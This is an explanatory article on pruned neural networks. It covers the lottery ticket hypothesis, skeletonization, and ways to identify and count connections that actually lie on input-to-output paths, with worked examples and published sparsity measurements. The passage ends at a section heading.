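# Working connections in pruned neural networks: what they show about a task and what they leave unexplained

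## Pruning, lottery tickets and the argument from what survives

Pruning a neural network means setting some of its weights to zero and keeping them there. Engineers do it mostly to save memory and computing time, because a trained network can often lose nine tenths of its weights and stay as accurate as before. Since the late 1980s, researchers have also pruned networks to understand them. They reason that if a network can still do its task without most of its connections, the remaining ones should show what the task requires and how the network does it. This inference has several steps, and explaining them requires some vocabulary and history.

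### A small network

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from its inputs through one or more layers of hidden neurons to its outputs. Each hidden neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). If W is the table of weights between two layers, b the list of biases and h the list of numbers coming in, the next layer computes

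ReLU(W h + b).

Every entry in W is one connection between two neurons. The output layer often leaves the ReLU out.

A network small enough to check by hand computes "exclusive or" (XOR), whose output should be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) build it as OR minus AND, which comes to this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
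y = h₁ − 2h₂

With one input on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is 1. With both on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The network has six weights. The four going into the hidden neurons are all 1, and the two going into the output are 1 and −2. The only nonzero bias is the −1 on h₂.

Training a larger network starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on labelled examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small batch of examples to estimate whether to raise or lower each weight. Much of the early pruning research used a network called LeNet-300-100, which has 784 inputs (one per pixel of a small image), hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs, for a total of 266,200 weights.

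### Removing weights and removing neurons

Researchers describe a pruned network using its weights and a mask, which is a list with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight pruned. If θ stands for all the weights and m for the mask, the pruned network is f(x; m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Direct sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask. Direct compression is the total number of weights divided by the number left, or 1/(1 − sparsity), so 90% sparsity is tenfold compression and 99% is a hundredfold. Researchers normally treat biases as unprunable and leave them out of the weight count, a convention noted in *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021).

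Pruning the −2 in the XOR network gives a direct sparsity of one sixth and a compression of 1.2. It also breaks the network, which now outputs 2 when both inputs are on.

That example removes a single weight, which is unstructured pruning. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, along with every connection into and out of them. Removing a neuron makes the tables of weights smaller, so any computer runs the network faster. Unstructured pruning leaves scattered zeros in tables of the same size, which saves time only on specialised hardware. It is more precise for studying how a network is connected, though, because it can leave a neuron with three of its 784 incoming connections.

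Pruning methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove. In 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues used second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much damage each removal would do. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues popularised magnitude pruning, a much cruder rule that removes the weights closest to zero, and it became the standard.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Han's group pruned a trained network and then continued training the remaining weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) added a step: they reset the surviving weights to their initial values before training them again.

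1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and set every entry of the mask to one.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Among the weights that the mask still keeps, find a set fraction with the smallest absolute values and change their mask entries to zero.
4. Return every surviving weight to its value in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is as sparse as desired.

On LeNet-300-100, each round pruned 20% of the remaining weights, with half that rate in the output layer to avoid cutting off the outputs. Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights and fifteen leave about 3.6%. Each round is a full training run, so the method takes a lot of compute, which Frankle and Carbin gave as their reason for not trying it on ImageNet, the large image collection that was then the usual test. Pruning all at once takes less compute, but it did not find tickets as small. They also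 tried carrying the trained weights from round to round and resetting them only at the end, but resetting them every round kept accuracy higher at small sizes.

Two later adjustments are common. The first is to rank the weights of different layers together instead of pruning every layer at the same rate. Frankle and Carbin did this for deep networks, where layers differ enormously in size and a uniform rate leaves the small ones with too few weights. In VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, one early layer has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. The second adjustment changes step 4. In Frankle's MIT thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the surviving weights return to their values from an early point in training instead of their initial values.

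### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The result surprised people because sparse networks had usually been hard to train from scratch, even when their wiring came from a larger network that worked well. Frankle and Carbin found that such a network trains well if its remaining connections are reset to their original starting weights.

The lottery ticket hypothesis generalises the finding. Take a dense network, meaning one with nothing pruned, with random starting weights θ₀. Suppose that in training it reaches its lowest loss on held-out validation data at step j, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which the sparse network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), trained on its own with the mask fixed, reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′ with accuracy a′, where

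j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m keeps far fewer weights than θ₀ contains.

A subnetwork that passes this test is a winning ticket. It consists of a mask and a set of starting values together.

Frankle and Carbin also used XOR as an example. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent the function, but only 17.6% of 1,000 randomly started networks of that size reached zero loss, compared with 92.9% of networks with ten hidden neurons. They then took ten-neuron networks that had reached zero loss, removed hidden neurons two at a time until two were left, and reset those two to their starting weights. After retraining, 84.9% of these networks reached zero loss again.

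The main experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes). In the first version of the paper, MNIST tickets with 9% of LeNet's weights converged 39% faster on average than the full network, and networks pruned by up to 98% still converged as fast as the full network and kept their accuracy. In the final version, which used different training settings, an MNIST ticket with 21.1% of the weights reached higher test accuracy than the full network in fewer steps, and one with 3.6% did about as well as the full network.

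For CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin (ICLR 2019) used convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters of weights across the whole image. A network with two convolutional layers, cut to 34% of its weights, converged 2.25 times faster than the original and became slower than it only when cut below 4.6%. Across the small networks for both datasets, they consistently found winning tickets below 10–20% of the original size.

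Winning tickets were harder to find in deeper networks. At the usual learning rate for VGG-19, Frankle and Carbin found none until they raised the rate gradually at the start of training. With that change, they found tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights. For ResNet-18, another deep image network, they found no setting that produced winning tickets at the usual learning rate.

In an influential control, Frankle and Carbin also kept a ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. These networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, which led them to conclude that the original starting values were an important part of why tickets win. Later experiments complicated that conclusion.

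These results concern what a subnetwork can do when trained alone. Frankle and Carbin also "conjecture (but do not empirically show)" that during ordinary training of the dense network, gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, so large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. Their experiments do not test this. The procedure identifies a ticket only after the dense network has finished training, and the ticket's success when trained alone does not show which weights were responsible for learning in the dense network.

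People often confuse the hypothesis with the conjecture, partly because the first version of the paper stated the hypothesis as a causal claim that training succeeds if one of the subnetworks had a lucky start. The final version moved the causal part into the conjecture, but by then people were using the name for both. The explanatory essay *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that "lottery ticket hypothesis" commonly refers to the conjecture, and also uses the term that way.

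### An older reason to prune

Frankle and Carbin wanted to explain why training works. Three decades earlier, in *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky had pruned partly to find out what a network had learned. They wanted to describe its behaviour with a few rules instead of many parameters. For this purpose, they wrote, one might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complicated one that is always right.

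They removed whole units, either inputs or hidden neurons, starting with the least relevant. A unit's relevance is the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it. They treated each unit's output as multiplied by a factor, with 1 for normal and 0 for absent, and computed how fast the error changes as the factor starts to fall from 1. One extra backward pass of the kind used in training gives this slope for all units at once. After each removal, they retrained the network until it performed to the required standard again.

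A small example shows how weights can mislead about which inputs a network needs. A network received four inputs. The first completely determined the answer, while the second and third were only correlated with it. After training, the average weights on the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which mirrors the correlations. The estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. The second input seemed moderately important from its weight, but the network could do without it.

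Another of their networks had to learn a rule with one exception. It had to answer yes when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden neuron handled the rule and had a relevance of 1.49, while another handled the exception and had a relevance of 0.17. Removing the less relevant neuron would leave a network that is easy to describe and gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right.

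In Mozer and Smolensky's best-known example, a network had to sort drawings of trains, each described by seven features, into eastbound and westbound. Two features are enough, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. An ordinary trained network used nearly all seven, since six of them correlate with the answer. When the method trimmed the inputs from seven to two, it kept one of the two sufficient pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would do so 9.5% of the time. Mozer and Smolensky saw no reason the method couldn't also be applied to individual connections, and reported that LeCun had independently developed a similar method that was.

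### The argument in five claims

The modern form of this hope is more ambitious, because the goal is to explain the whole network starting from individual connections. It can be broken down into five claims.

1. Only connections on a path from an input to an output do any work.
2. What survives pruning is what the trained network uses.
3. What the network uses is what the task needs.
4. Fewer connections make a network easier to understand.
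5. The pruned network explains the original one.

The first claim is only about wiring. Vysogorets and Kempe call a connection inactive if its value doesn't affect the network's output for any input. In the earlier XOR network with the −2 pruned, the mask counts the two connections into h₂ as survivors, but h₂ no longer connects to the output, so their values have no effect on it. On this view, one should remove such connections before interpreting the rest.

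The second claim is about what training produced rather than about wiring. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, pruned trained networks to find their "true" size. They did not retrain between cuts because they wanted to measure the solution the network had learned, which may be larger than the smallest network able to do the same job. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pruned small language models to isolate the circuits the models use for simple Python tasks. A circuit is the part of a network said to carry out one behaviour.

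The third claim draws a conclusion about the task from one trained network. Frankle and Carbin hypothesize a version of it. Because finding a winning ticket takes so much training data, they suggest, its wiring may encode assumptions that suit the particular task. If so, studying the wiring could teach us something about digits or photographs, much as the trimmed train network shows two features that are enough to tell east from west.

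In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), Gao's team described their central bet that a network with many neurons but only a few dozen connections to each might be simpler and easier to understand. Their main numerical measure of interpretability was therefore the number of connections in a circuit, averaged over 20 tasks. One of their circuits, which decides whether Python text should close with a single or a double quotation mark, has nine connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from a similar idea in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They reason that a weight of zero contributes nothing and needs no explanation, so the remaining question is whether people can understand the nonzero weights.

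The last claim extends the explanation from the pruned network to the original one, which is the network researchers wanted to understand. Mozer and Smolensky relied on this claim when they treated a skeleton as a substitute for the full network, and so do Gao and colleagues when they explain how a language model closes a string by describing the nine connections left after pruning. For the claim to hold, the pruned network must not only give correct answers but also be faithful, which means that it reaches those answers in the way the full network does.

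## What a working connection is and how to count them

The claim about wiring is the easiest of the five to check. Whether a connection lies on a path from an input to an output depends only on the mask, so you can check it without running the network or looking at any data. The check still needs care, mainly because a neuron that receives no input can still affect the network's output through its bias.

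### Sources, sinks and paths

A source is a hidden neuron with no surviving incoming connection. It receives no information about the input, so its output is constant. A sink is a hidden neuron with no surviving outgoing connection, so its output reaches no other neuron. Graph theory uses the two words differently. In *Pruning-Aware Merging for Efficient Multitask Inference* (2019), for instance, the source nodes are the input neurons and the sink nodes are the tasks the network performs.

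A path starts at an input, follows surviving connections forward and ends at an output. A working connection is a surviving connection that lies on at least one path. This procedure finds them all:

1. List every hidden neuron that is a source or a sink.
2. Delete every surviving connection into or out of those neurons.
3. Go back to step 1, and stop when a round deletes nothing.
4. Count the connections that are left.

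Take a network with three inputs (x1 to x3), two hidden layers of three neurons each (a1 to a3 and b1 to b3) and one output, y. It has 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 weights. Suppose ten of them survive pruning:

- from the inputs to the first hidden layer: x1–a1, x2–a1, x2–a2, x3–a2
- from the first hidden layer to the second: a1–b1, a2–b3, a3–b1, a3–b2
- from the second hidden layer to the output: b1–y, b2–y

Neuron a3 is a source and b3 is a sink, so round one deletes a3–b1, a3–b2 and a2–b3. This leaves a2 with no outgoing connections and b2 with no incoming ones, although both neurons had each kind at the start. Round two therefore deletes x2–a2, x3–a2 and b2–y. Round three deletes nothing. The four remaining connections are x1–a1, x2–a1, a1–b1 and b1–y.

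Direct compression is 21/10 = 2.1 (52% sparsity), while effective compression is 21/4 = 5.25 (81% sparsity). Input x3 has a surviving connection but can't affect the network's answer. Stopping after one round would give a count of seven working connections and make it seem that the network uses x3. Each round carries the deletions one layer further, so a deep network can need as many rounds as it has hidden layers.

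Researchers have given the idea several names. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) distinguishes "actual sparsity", which counts only the weights that pruning removed, from "effective sparsity", which also counts the remaining weights that are disconnected. Vysogorets and Kempe adopted the second term and argued that effective sparsity should replace the direct count of removed weights. Their example is also a 21-weight network with ten weights left after pruning, but in theirs five connections work, which gives a compression of 21/5, or 4.2.

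Lin, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond*, had to remove what they call "useless connections" before proving theorems about how sparsity affects training. They list four cases: neurons that start with no outgoing connection, neurons that lose their last outgoing connection during the removal, and the same two cases for incoming connections. They call a neuron "effective" if it lies on a path from an input to an output.

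In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025) call the leftover weights "obsolete" and remove them after pruning. *Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks* (2025) calls some of the neurons its method removed from randomly wired networks "dead-end nodes".

### Two searches instead of repeated deletion

Two searches give the same answer more quickly. The first starts at the inputs and follows surviving connections forward, layer by layer, marking every neuron it reaches. The second starts at the outputs and does the same backwards. A surviving connection works if the forward search marked the neuron it leaves and the backward search marked the neuron it enters.

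In the example, the forward search marks a1, a2, b1, b3 and y, but not a3 or b2. The backward search from y marks b1, b2, a1, a3, x1 and x2, but not b3, a2 or x3. Only x1–a1, x2–a1, a1–b1 and b1–y pass both tests. Each search checks each surviving connection once, however deep the network is.

The two methods always agree on a feed-forward network. Repeated deletion can't break a path from input to output, because every hidden neuron on the path has a connection coming in and one going out, and so is neither a source nor a sink. Repeated deletion also removes every connection that isn't on such a path. When it stops, every hidden neuron that still has a connection has at least one on each side. From any remaining connection, one can therefore keep moving forward to a later layer until reaching an output, and backward to an earlier layer until reaching an input.

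That argument fails if the network contains loops. Suppose two neurons feed each other, and one of them also feeds the output, but no input reaches either. Each has an incoming connection, so neither is a source, and repeated deletion does not remove them. The forward search never reaches them. The searches are therefore safer for recurrent networks.

Pruning one more weight can never raise the number of working connections, but it can lower it by any amount, from zero to the full count. In the example, pruning a3–b2 leaves the count at four, while pruning b1–y reduces it to zero. A mask with fewer survivors can also have more working connections than a mask with many. The example mask has ten survivors, of which four work. Keeping only those four and adding x3–a1 gives five survivors, all of which work.

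This makes effective sparsity hard to set in advance. Vysogorets and Kempe therefore order masks so that each is contained in the one before it. Effective sparsity then never decreases from one mask to the next, so they can use binary search to find the mask closest to a target.

### Folding constants into biases

Deleting a sink's connections never changes what the network computes, but deleting a source's connections can, because a source still outputs a constant.

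In a numerical version of the example, the four working weights are all 1, and b1 has a bias of −1. The source a3 has a bias of 0.5, a weight of 2 to b1 and a weight of −1 to b2. Neuron b2 has a bias of 0.8 and a weight of 3 to y. The remaining biases are zero, and x1 and x2 are each either 0 or 1.

For every input, a3 outputs ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. This adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to b1's input, which cancels the bias there, and subtracts 0.5 from b2's input. So b2 always outputs ReLU(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3, which adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the network's output. Altogether, y = x1 + x2 + 0.9.

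Deleting the six idle connections without changing the biases removes the term 0.9 and restores the full effect of b1's bias of −1, so y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

| Inputs switched on | Full pruned network | Idle connections deleted, biases unchanged | Idle connections deleted, constants folded in |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| one | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| both | 2.9 | 1 | 2.9 |

The network used to add its inputs, but now it computes AND. Adding a constant to the output wouldn't fix this, because the error is 0.9 in one row and 1.9 in the other two.

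The remedy is to fold each source's constant into the next layer before deleting its connections. Multiply the constant by each outgoing weight and add the result to the bias of the neuron at the other end:

new bias of b1 = −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0
new bias of b2 = 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3
new bias of y = 0 + 3 × ReLU(0.3) = 0.9

The order matters because working out b2's constant before folding in a3's would give 0.8 instead of 0.3, and a bias of 2.4 on the output. Folding doesn't add to the usual count, which excludes biases.

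Programmers had automated this by the 1990s. The pruning code of the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, in a file that Schreiner (1994) began and others revised until 1998, counts the links into and out of each unit and removes hidden units that lack either. Before removing a unit with no incoming links, the code adds the unit's output, multiplied by the link weight, to the bias of each successor. It repeats the process until a pass removes nothing. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) recommends the same bias adjustment before removing the unit.

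The better-known paper *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) says that neurons with no input connections or no output connections "may be safely pruned", along with any connections still attached to them. This is true of neurons with no output connections. But a neuron with no input connections still outputs a constant, so removing it is safe only if that constant is zero or has been folded into the next layer's biases, a step the paper omits.

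Han and colleagues added that retraining does this clean-up automatically. They argued that a dead neuron contributes nothing to the loss, so only regularisation, a penalty on large weights, acts on its remaining weights, and it shrinks them to zero. This argument has the same gap, because if a source outputs 0.5, its outgoing weights do affect the loss, and training will adjust them like any others.

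Even for a sink, the shrinking is gradual. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, plain gradient descent with the usual squared penalty multiplies an idle weight by 0.99995 at each step, which leaves it at 61% of its original size after 10,000 steps. Removing it still requires tracing paths or a later round of magnitude pruning.

Lin and colleagues allow removing a source's outgoing connections only if the neuron has no bias and its activation function turns zero into zero. ReLU meets the second condition, but the sigmoid, an older activation function, turns zero into 0.5, so a sigmoid source outputs that constant even without a bias.

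### A path score for every connection

Vysogorets and Kempe find the idle connections with one forward and one backward pass through the network, using ordinary training software. They compute a score that Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues devised in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) to decide which weights to prune before training.

The calculation uses a modified copy of the pruned network. Every weight becomes its absolute value, every input is set to 1, and the nonlinear functions are taken out, which makes the network linear. Biases are left out too. For a network with three layers of weights, the sum of the outputs is then

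R = 1ᵀ |W₃| |W₂| |W₁| 1,

where the W's are the tables of weights after masking and each 1 is a list of ones. Multiplying this out gives one term for each path, namely the product of the absolute weights along it. R is the sum of these products over all paths.

A path crosses a connection with weight w either once or not at all, so R = A + |w|B, where neither A nor B contains w. The slope of R with respect to |w| is B. Multiplying this slope by |w| gives the connection's path score, |w|B, which is the sum of the products over the paths that use the connection. No term in the sum is negative, so terms can't cancel. If the surviving weights are all nonzero, the score is therefore zero exactly when no path uses the connection. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes in training, gives the slope for every weight at once.

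Each change to the network prevents a false zero. With signed weights, two paths could cancel. An input of zero would hide every connection that leaves it. A nonlinear function might block a path by giving zero. (ReLU wouldn't do so here, since every number in the modified network is zero or positive, but other functions could distort the sums.)

The score is also the product of three factors: the total over all routes from the inputs to the connection's start, the connection's own absolute weight, and the total over all routes from its end to the outputs. The same two searches give the two totals if they carry numbers instead of marks. If every surviving weight in the example is 1, each total is the number of routes.

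| Connection | Routes from an input to its start | Routes from its end to y | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1–a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2–a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2–a2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3–a2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a1–b1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a2–b3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a3–b1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a3–b2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b1–y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b2–y | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 2 in each of the three layers, because two paths run through the network and each crosses every layer once. The total score entering a hidden neuron equals the total leaving it. At a1, for example, 1 + 1 = 2. Tanaka and colleagues proved general versions of both facts for a wide class of gradient-based pruning scores.

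Layer-collapse occurs when a pruning method removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have some to spare. If every layer's scores have the same total, the average score must be lower in a large layer than in a small one, so a method that removes the lowest-scoring weights all at once can remove the entire large layer.

They calculate the maximum compression without layer-collapse as the number of weights divided by the number of layers, which is 21/3 = 7 in the example. This leaves one weight per layer, which doesn't guarantee a working network. Keeping x1–a1, a1–b1 and b1–y leaves a path from input to output, but keeping x1–a1, a2–b2 and b3–y leaves no working connections, even though no layer is empty.

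The path score can go wrong in a very deep network because numbers become too small or too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. A lone path of 25 weights, each equal to 0.01, has a product of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is rounded to zero, so all 25 connections would look idle. Vysogorets and Kempe note that deep models may need their weights rescaled to avoid such problems. Setting all surviving weights to 1 prevents this rounding, but the number of paths can then be too large to represent. A dense network with 16 layers of 512 neurons, for example, has about 10⁴³ paths. The searches with plain marks avoid both problems.

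Zahn and colleagues use a similar calculation to study wiring patterns. They multiply the masks of successive layers, and each entry in the product is the number of paths from one neuron to another. In the example, multiplying all three masks gives one path from x1 to y, one from x2 and none from x3.

### Where paths and effects part

Vysogorets and Kempe define an inactive connection by its effect on the output, but they test for it by checking whether any path uses it. They claim that a connection is inactive if and only if no path does. The two conditions mostly coincide, but neither implies the other.

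If a connection's source has a bias, the connection can be idle by the path test and still affect the output. In the numerical example, no path uses a3–b1, but raising its weight from 2 to 3 raises b1's total by 0.5, which changes the output whenever an input is on. Adding the connection's constant contribution to b1's bias before deleting the connection resolves this conflict.

Another option is to count each bias as a connection from an extra input that is always 1, as Lin and colleagues do in their theorems. Then a3 is no longer a source, and a3–b1 works. Keeping the biases, as absolute values, in the path-score calculation gives the same result. But both methods count a connection as working if anything reaches the output through it, even a constant. To learn how the network uses its inputs, it is better to fold the constants in and leave them out of the count.

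The rule also fails in the other direction when a ReLU never fires. For example, any network could contain a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), where each input is either 0 or 1. The sum inside never rises above −1, so the neuron always outputs zero. Its outgoing connection lies on a path but has no effect, whether its weight is 5 or 5,000. The neuron's incoming connections are harder to classify. Deleting one does nothing, but raising its weight from 1 to 4 would make the neuron fire whenever that input is 1.

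*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* instead identifies disconnected weights as those that receive no gradient, meaning that the loss has zero slope with respect to them. On real data, this test agrees with the definition based on effects rather than the one based on paths. The outgoing weights of a3 would receive a gradient, whereas the weights into and out of the silent neuron would not.

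Some researchers look only at whether neurons fire. *AP* (2022) separates "statically dead" neurons, which have lost all their weights, from "dynamically dead" ones, which still have weights but output zero. The paper repeatedly pruned 20% of the remaining weights of ResNet-20, a convolutional image network. Static death rose as expected, but dynamic death tended to fall. Its measure of dynamic death averages over training examples, so it includes neurons that are silent for some images but active for others, and doesn't show how many never fire.

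*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) counts dead neurons, which output zero for every validation image. It tested three small networks, with 12, 16 and 24 hidden neurons, each trained to tell two digits apart. None had a dead neuron before or after magnitude pruning removed 95% of the weights. The paper concludes that the essential connections are spread over the whole hidden layer.

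Their test can't establish that every neuron takes part. A source with a positive bias outputs a positive number for every image, and a sink may fire normally while its output goes nowhere, so both would pass as live. One also has to trace the paths to learn whether every neuron takes part.

### Cancelling paths and tiny weights

Two paths can cancel. Let one input feed two hidden neurons with weights of 1, and let the output add the first neuron and subtract the second. Then

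y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0

for every x. All four connections work by the path test. Each one also has an effect, since deleting any single connection makes the output vary with x. But deleting all four together changes nothing. Connections can therefore work individually and be pointless as a group, and neither paths nor single-connection effects will reveal it.

A path test also treats a weight of 0.000001 the same as a weight of 1. If x1–a1 had the smaller weight in the example, x1 would have almost no influence on the answer, but the count of working connections would still be four. The size of the path score helps here because, in a ReLU network without biases and with inputs between −1 and 1, deleting one connection changes the outputs by at most its path score in total. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, so only the absolute weights on the way to the outputs can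 make the change grow.

A connection with a very small score hardly matters on its own, but one with a large score may not matter either, because the paths through it may cancel or run through a neuron that never fires. The working count is best read as an upper limit on how many connections the network needs to compute its current function, provided the constants have been folded in.

### Skip connections and shared filters

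Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's output past one or more layers and add it to a later one. The copy has no weight of its own to prune, but paths can run along it. Suppose the example had skip connections that add a1 to b1, a2 to b2 and a3 to b3. Then a2 can reach the output through b2, so x2–a2, x3–a2 and b2–y become working connections. Although the mask is the same, the count rises from four to seven, effective compression falls from 5.25 to 3, and x3 can now affect the output.

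With skip connections, a network can lose every weight in a layer and still have paths from input to output. Vysogorets and Kempe suggest this may be why magnitude pruning could go further on ResNet-50, which has skip connections, than on most of the models they tried. The same path score works for such networks as long as the modified network includes each skip connection with a fixed weight of 1.

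Counting connections in a convolutional network requires deciding what counts as a neuron and what counts as a connection. Researchers usually treat each channel, the map that one filter produces as it slides over the image, as a single neuron. A small grid of weights called a kernel, often 3 by 3, connects two channels in successive layers. Pruning removes that connection only if it removes every weight in the kernel.

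Treating each channel as a single unit makes sources, the units with no incoming connections left, much rarer. If pruning removes 90% of weights at random, an ordinary neuron with 64 inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of losing all of them. A channel with 64 incoming kernels of nine weights each has 576 incoming weights, and its chance of losing them all is less than 1 in 10²⁶. Vysogorets and Kempe say this grouping is why the two ways of counting differed less in purely convolutional networks.

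Weight sharing also creates exceptions at the edges of an image. Networks usually surround each map with a border of zeros so that a filter can be centred on the outermost pixels. If a map has shrunk to a single pixel, only the centre weight of a 3-by-3 kernel is multiplied by data, and the other eight are multiplied by zeros. A search over channels would count all nine as working. The path score counts them correctly if the modified network keeps the zero border.

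The border also interferes with folding. If a source channel outputs 0.5 everywhere and the next kernel is nine ones, the channel adds 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 to a pixel in the middle of the next map but only 4 × 0.5 = 2 to a corner pixel, where five of the nine weights fall on the zero-padded border. A single bias can't match both values, so an exact correction would need a separate constant for each position.

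*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) counts each kernel, rather than each weight, as one connection, in order to produce diagrams that people can follow. It traces paths to a single channel in the middle of a network and measures sparsity only among the kernels that can affect that channel. One channel in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, has 12,864 kernels before it, and the paper shows an approximate circuit with 13.

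Which connections count as working therefore depends on which unit is treated as the output. In the 21-weight example, b3 is a sink, so it contributes nothing to y. If b3 is treated as the output instead, the working connections are x2–a2, x3–a2 and a2–b3, none of which is among the four that work for y.

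## How far the working count departs from the raw count

The number of working connections can equal the number of surviving ones or be less than a tenth of it. The fullest measurements are in the 2023 journal version of *Connectivity Matters*, where Vysogorets and Kempe compared eight pruning methods on seven networks and calculated compression from both counts.

### Eight methods, seven networks

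| Method | When it prunes | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | before training | removes the same share of every layer at random |
| SNIP | before training | removes weights whose loss would barely change the error, judged by the weight times the slope of the loss |
| Iterative SNIP | before training | does the same over 300 rounds, with new scores each time |
| GraSP | before training | tries to preserve the flow of gradients through the network |
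| SynFlow | before training | removes the lowest path scores, over 100 rounds |
| Magnitude | after training | removes the smallest weights in the whole network |
| LAMP | after training | removes the smallest weights relative to others in their layer |
| Continuous sparsification | during training | learns the mask along with the weights |

Layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP) scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large. The largest weight in every layer therefore scores 1, the maximum, so LAMP does not empty one layer while another still has more than one weight. But the score does not depend on whether the surviving weights form paths.

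Vysogorets and Kempe tested LeNet-300-100 on MNIST, LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 on the 100-class CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, and ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. They trained each subnetwork from its original random weights, even when LAMP had selected it after training. LeNet-300-100 was trained for 160 passes through the data in batches of 100, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold three times. They repeated every run outside ImageNet three times. Their graphs of effective against direct compression show the three of five random seeds whose subnetworks stayed connected longest, so a typical run would disconnect somewhat sooner.

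### A tenfold gap at 99% sparsity

Random pruning of LeNet-300-100 to 100-fold direct compression gave about 1,000-fold effective compression. Of the 2,662 surviving connections, about 270 worked. SynFlow showed no gap between direct and effective compression at the same direct compression.

A short calculation explains the loss. Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, derived a formula for the expected number of working connections between two layers of a randomly pruned network:

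working connections ≈ p × F × B.

Here p is the share of weights kept between the two layers, F is the number of neurons in the earlier layer that an input can reach, and B is the number in the later layer that can reach an output.

In LeNet-300-100, each neuron in the second hidden layer has only ten outgoing weights, one per digit. At 99% sparsity, it loses all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, which leaves roughly ten of the 100 neurons connected to an output. A neuron in the first hidden layer can affect the output only if it keeps a connection to one of those ten, and about 27 of 300 do. The other 273 still have about 2,100 surviving connections from the inputs, but these have no effect on the output.

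The bottleneck is the small output layer, so pruning it less should close the gap. Vysogorets and Kempe devised a rule for this, which they call ideal gas quotas. A layer with n weights keeps a share 1/(cn + 1) of them, where c is the same for every layer and sets the overall sparsity. Large layers therefore lose a greater share than small ones. Applying Pasande and colleagues' formula to both schemes at 99% sparsity gives these averages:

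| Layer of weights | Total | Same rate: surviving | Same rate: working | Quotas: surviving | Quotas: working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 235,200 | 2,352 | 215 | 1,087 | 1,056 |
| First to second hidden layer | 30,000 | 300 | 29 | 1,053 | 1,025 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 522 | 522 |
| Whole network | 266,200 | 2,662 | about 250 | 2,662 | about 2,600 |

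Both masks are random and have the same direct sparsity, but one has ten times as many working connections as the other. Neither pruning scheme uses the digit data, so the task can't explain the difference. It comes entirely from how the schemes divide the cuts among the layers.

Other methods also left large gaps between the two counts. At high enough compression, LAMP's effective compression reached ten times its direct compression on every network, so at least nine in ten of the surviving connections were idle. When magnitude pruning took ResNet-50 just past 99% direct sparsity, the network was about a hundred times less dense by the working count than by the raw count. Magnitude pruning disconnected most of the other networks, including LeNet-5 and VGG-19, before the gap grew that large. ResNet-50 probably stayed connected because of its skip connections.

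### Why SynFlow and iterative SNIP leave no gap
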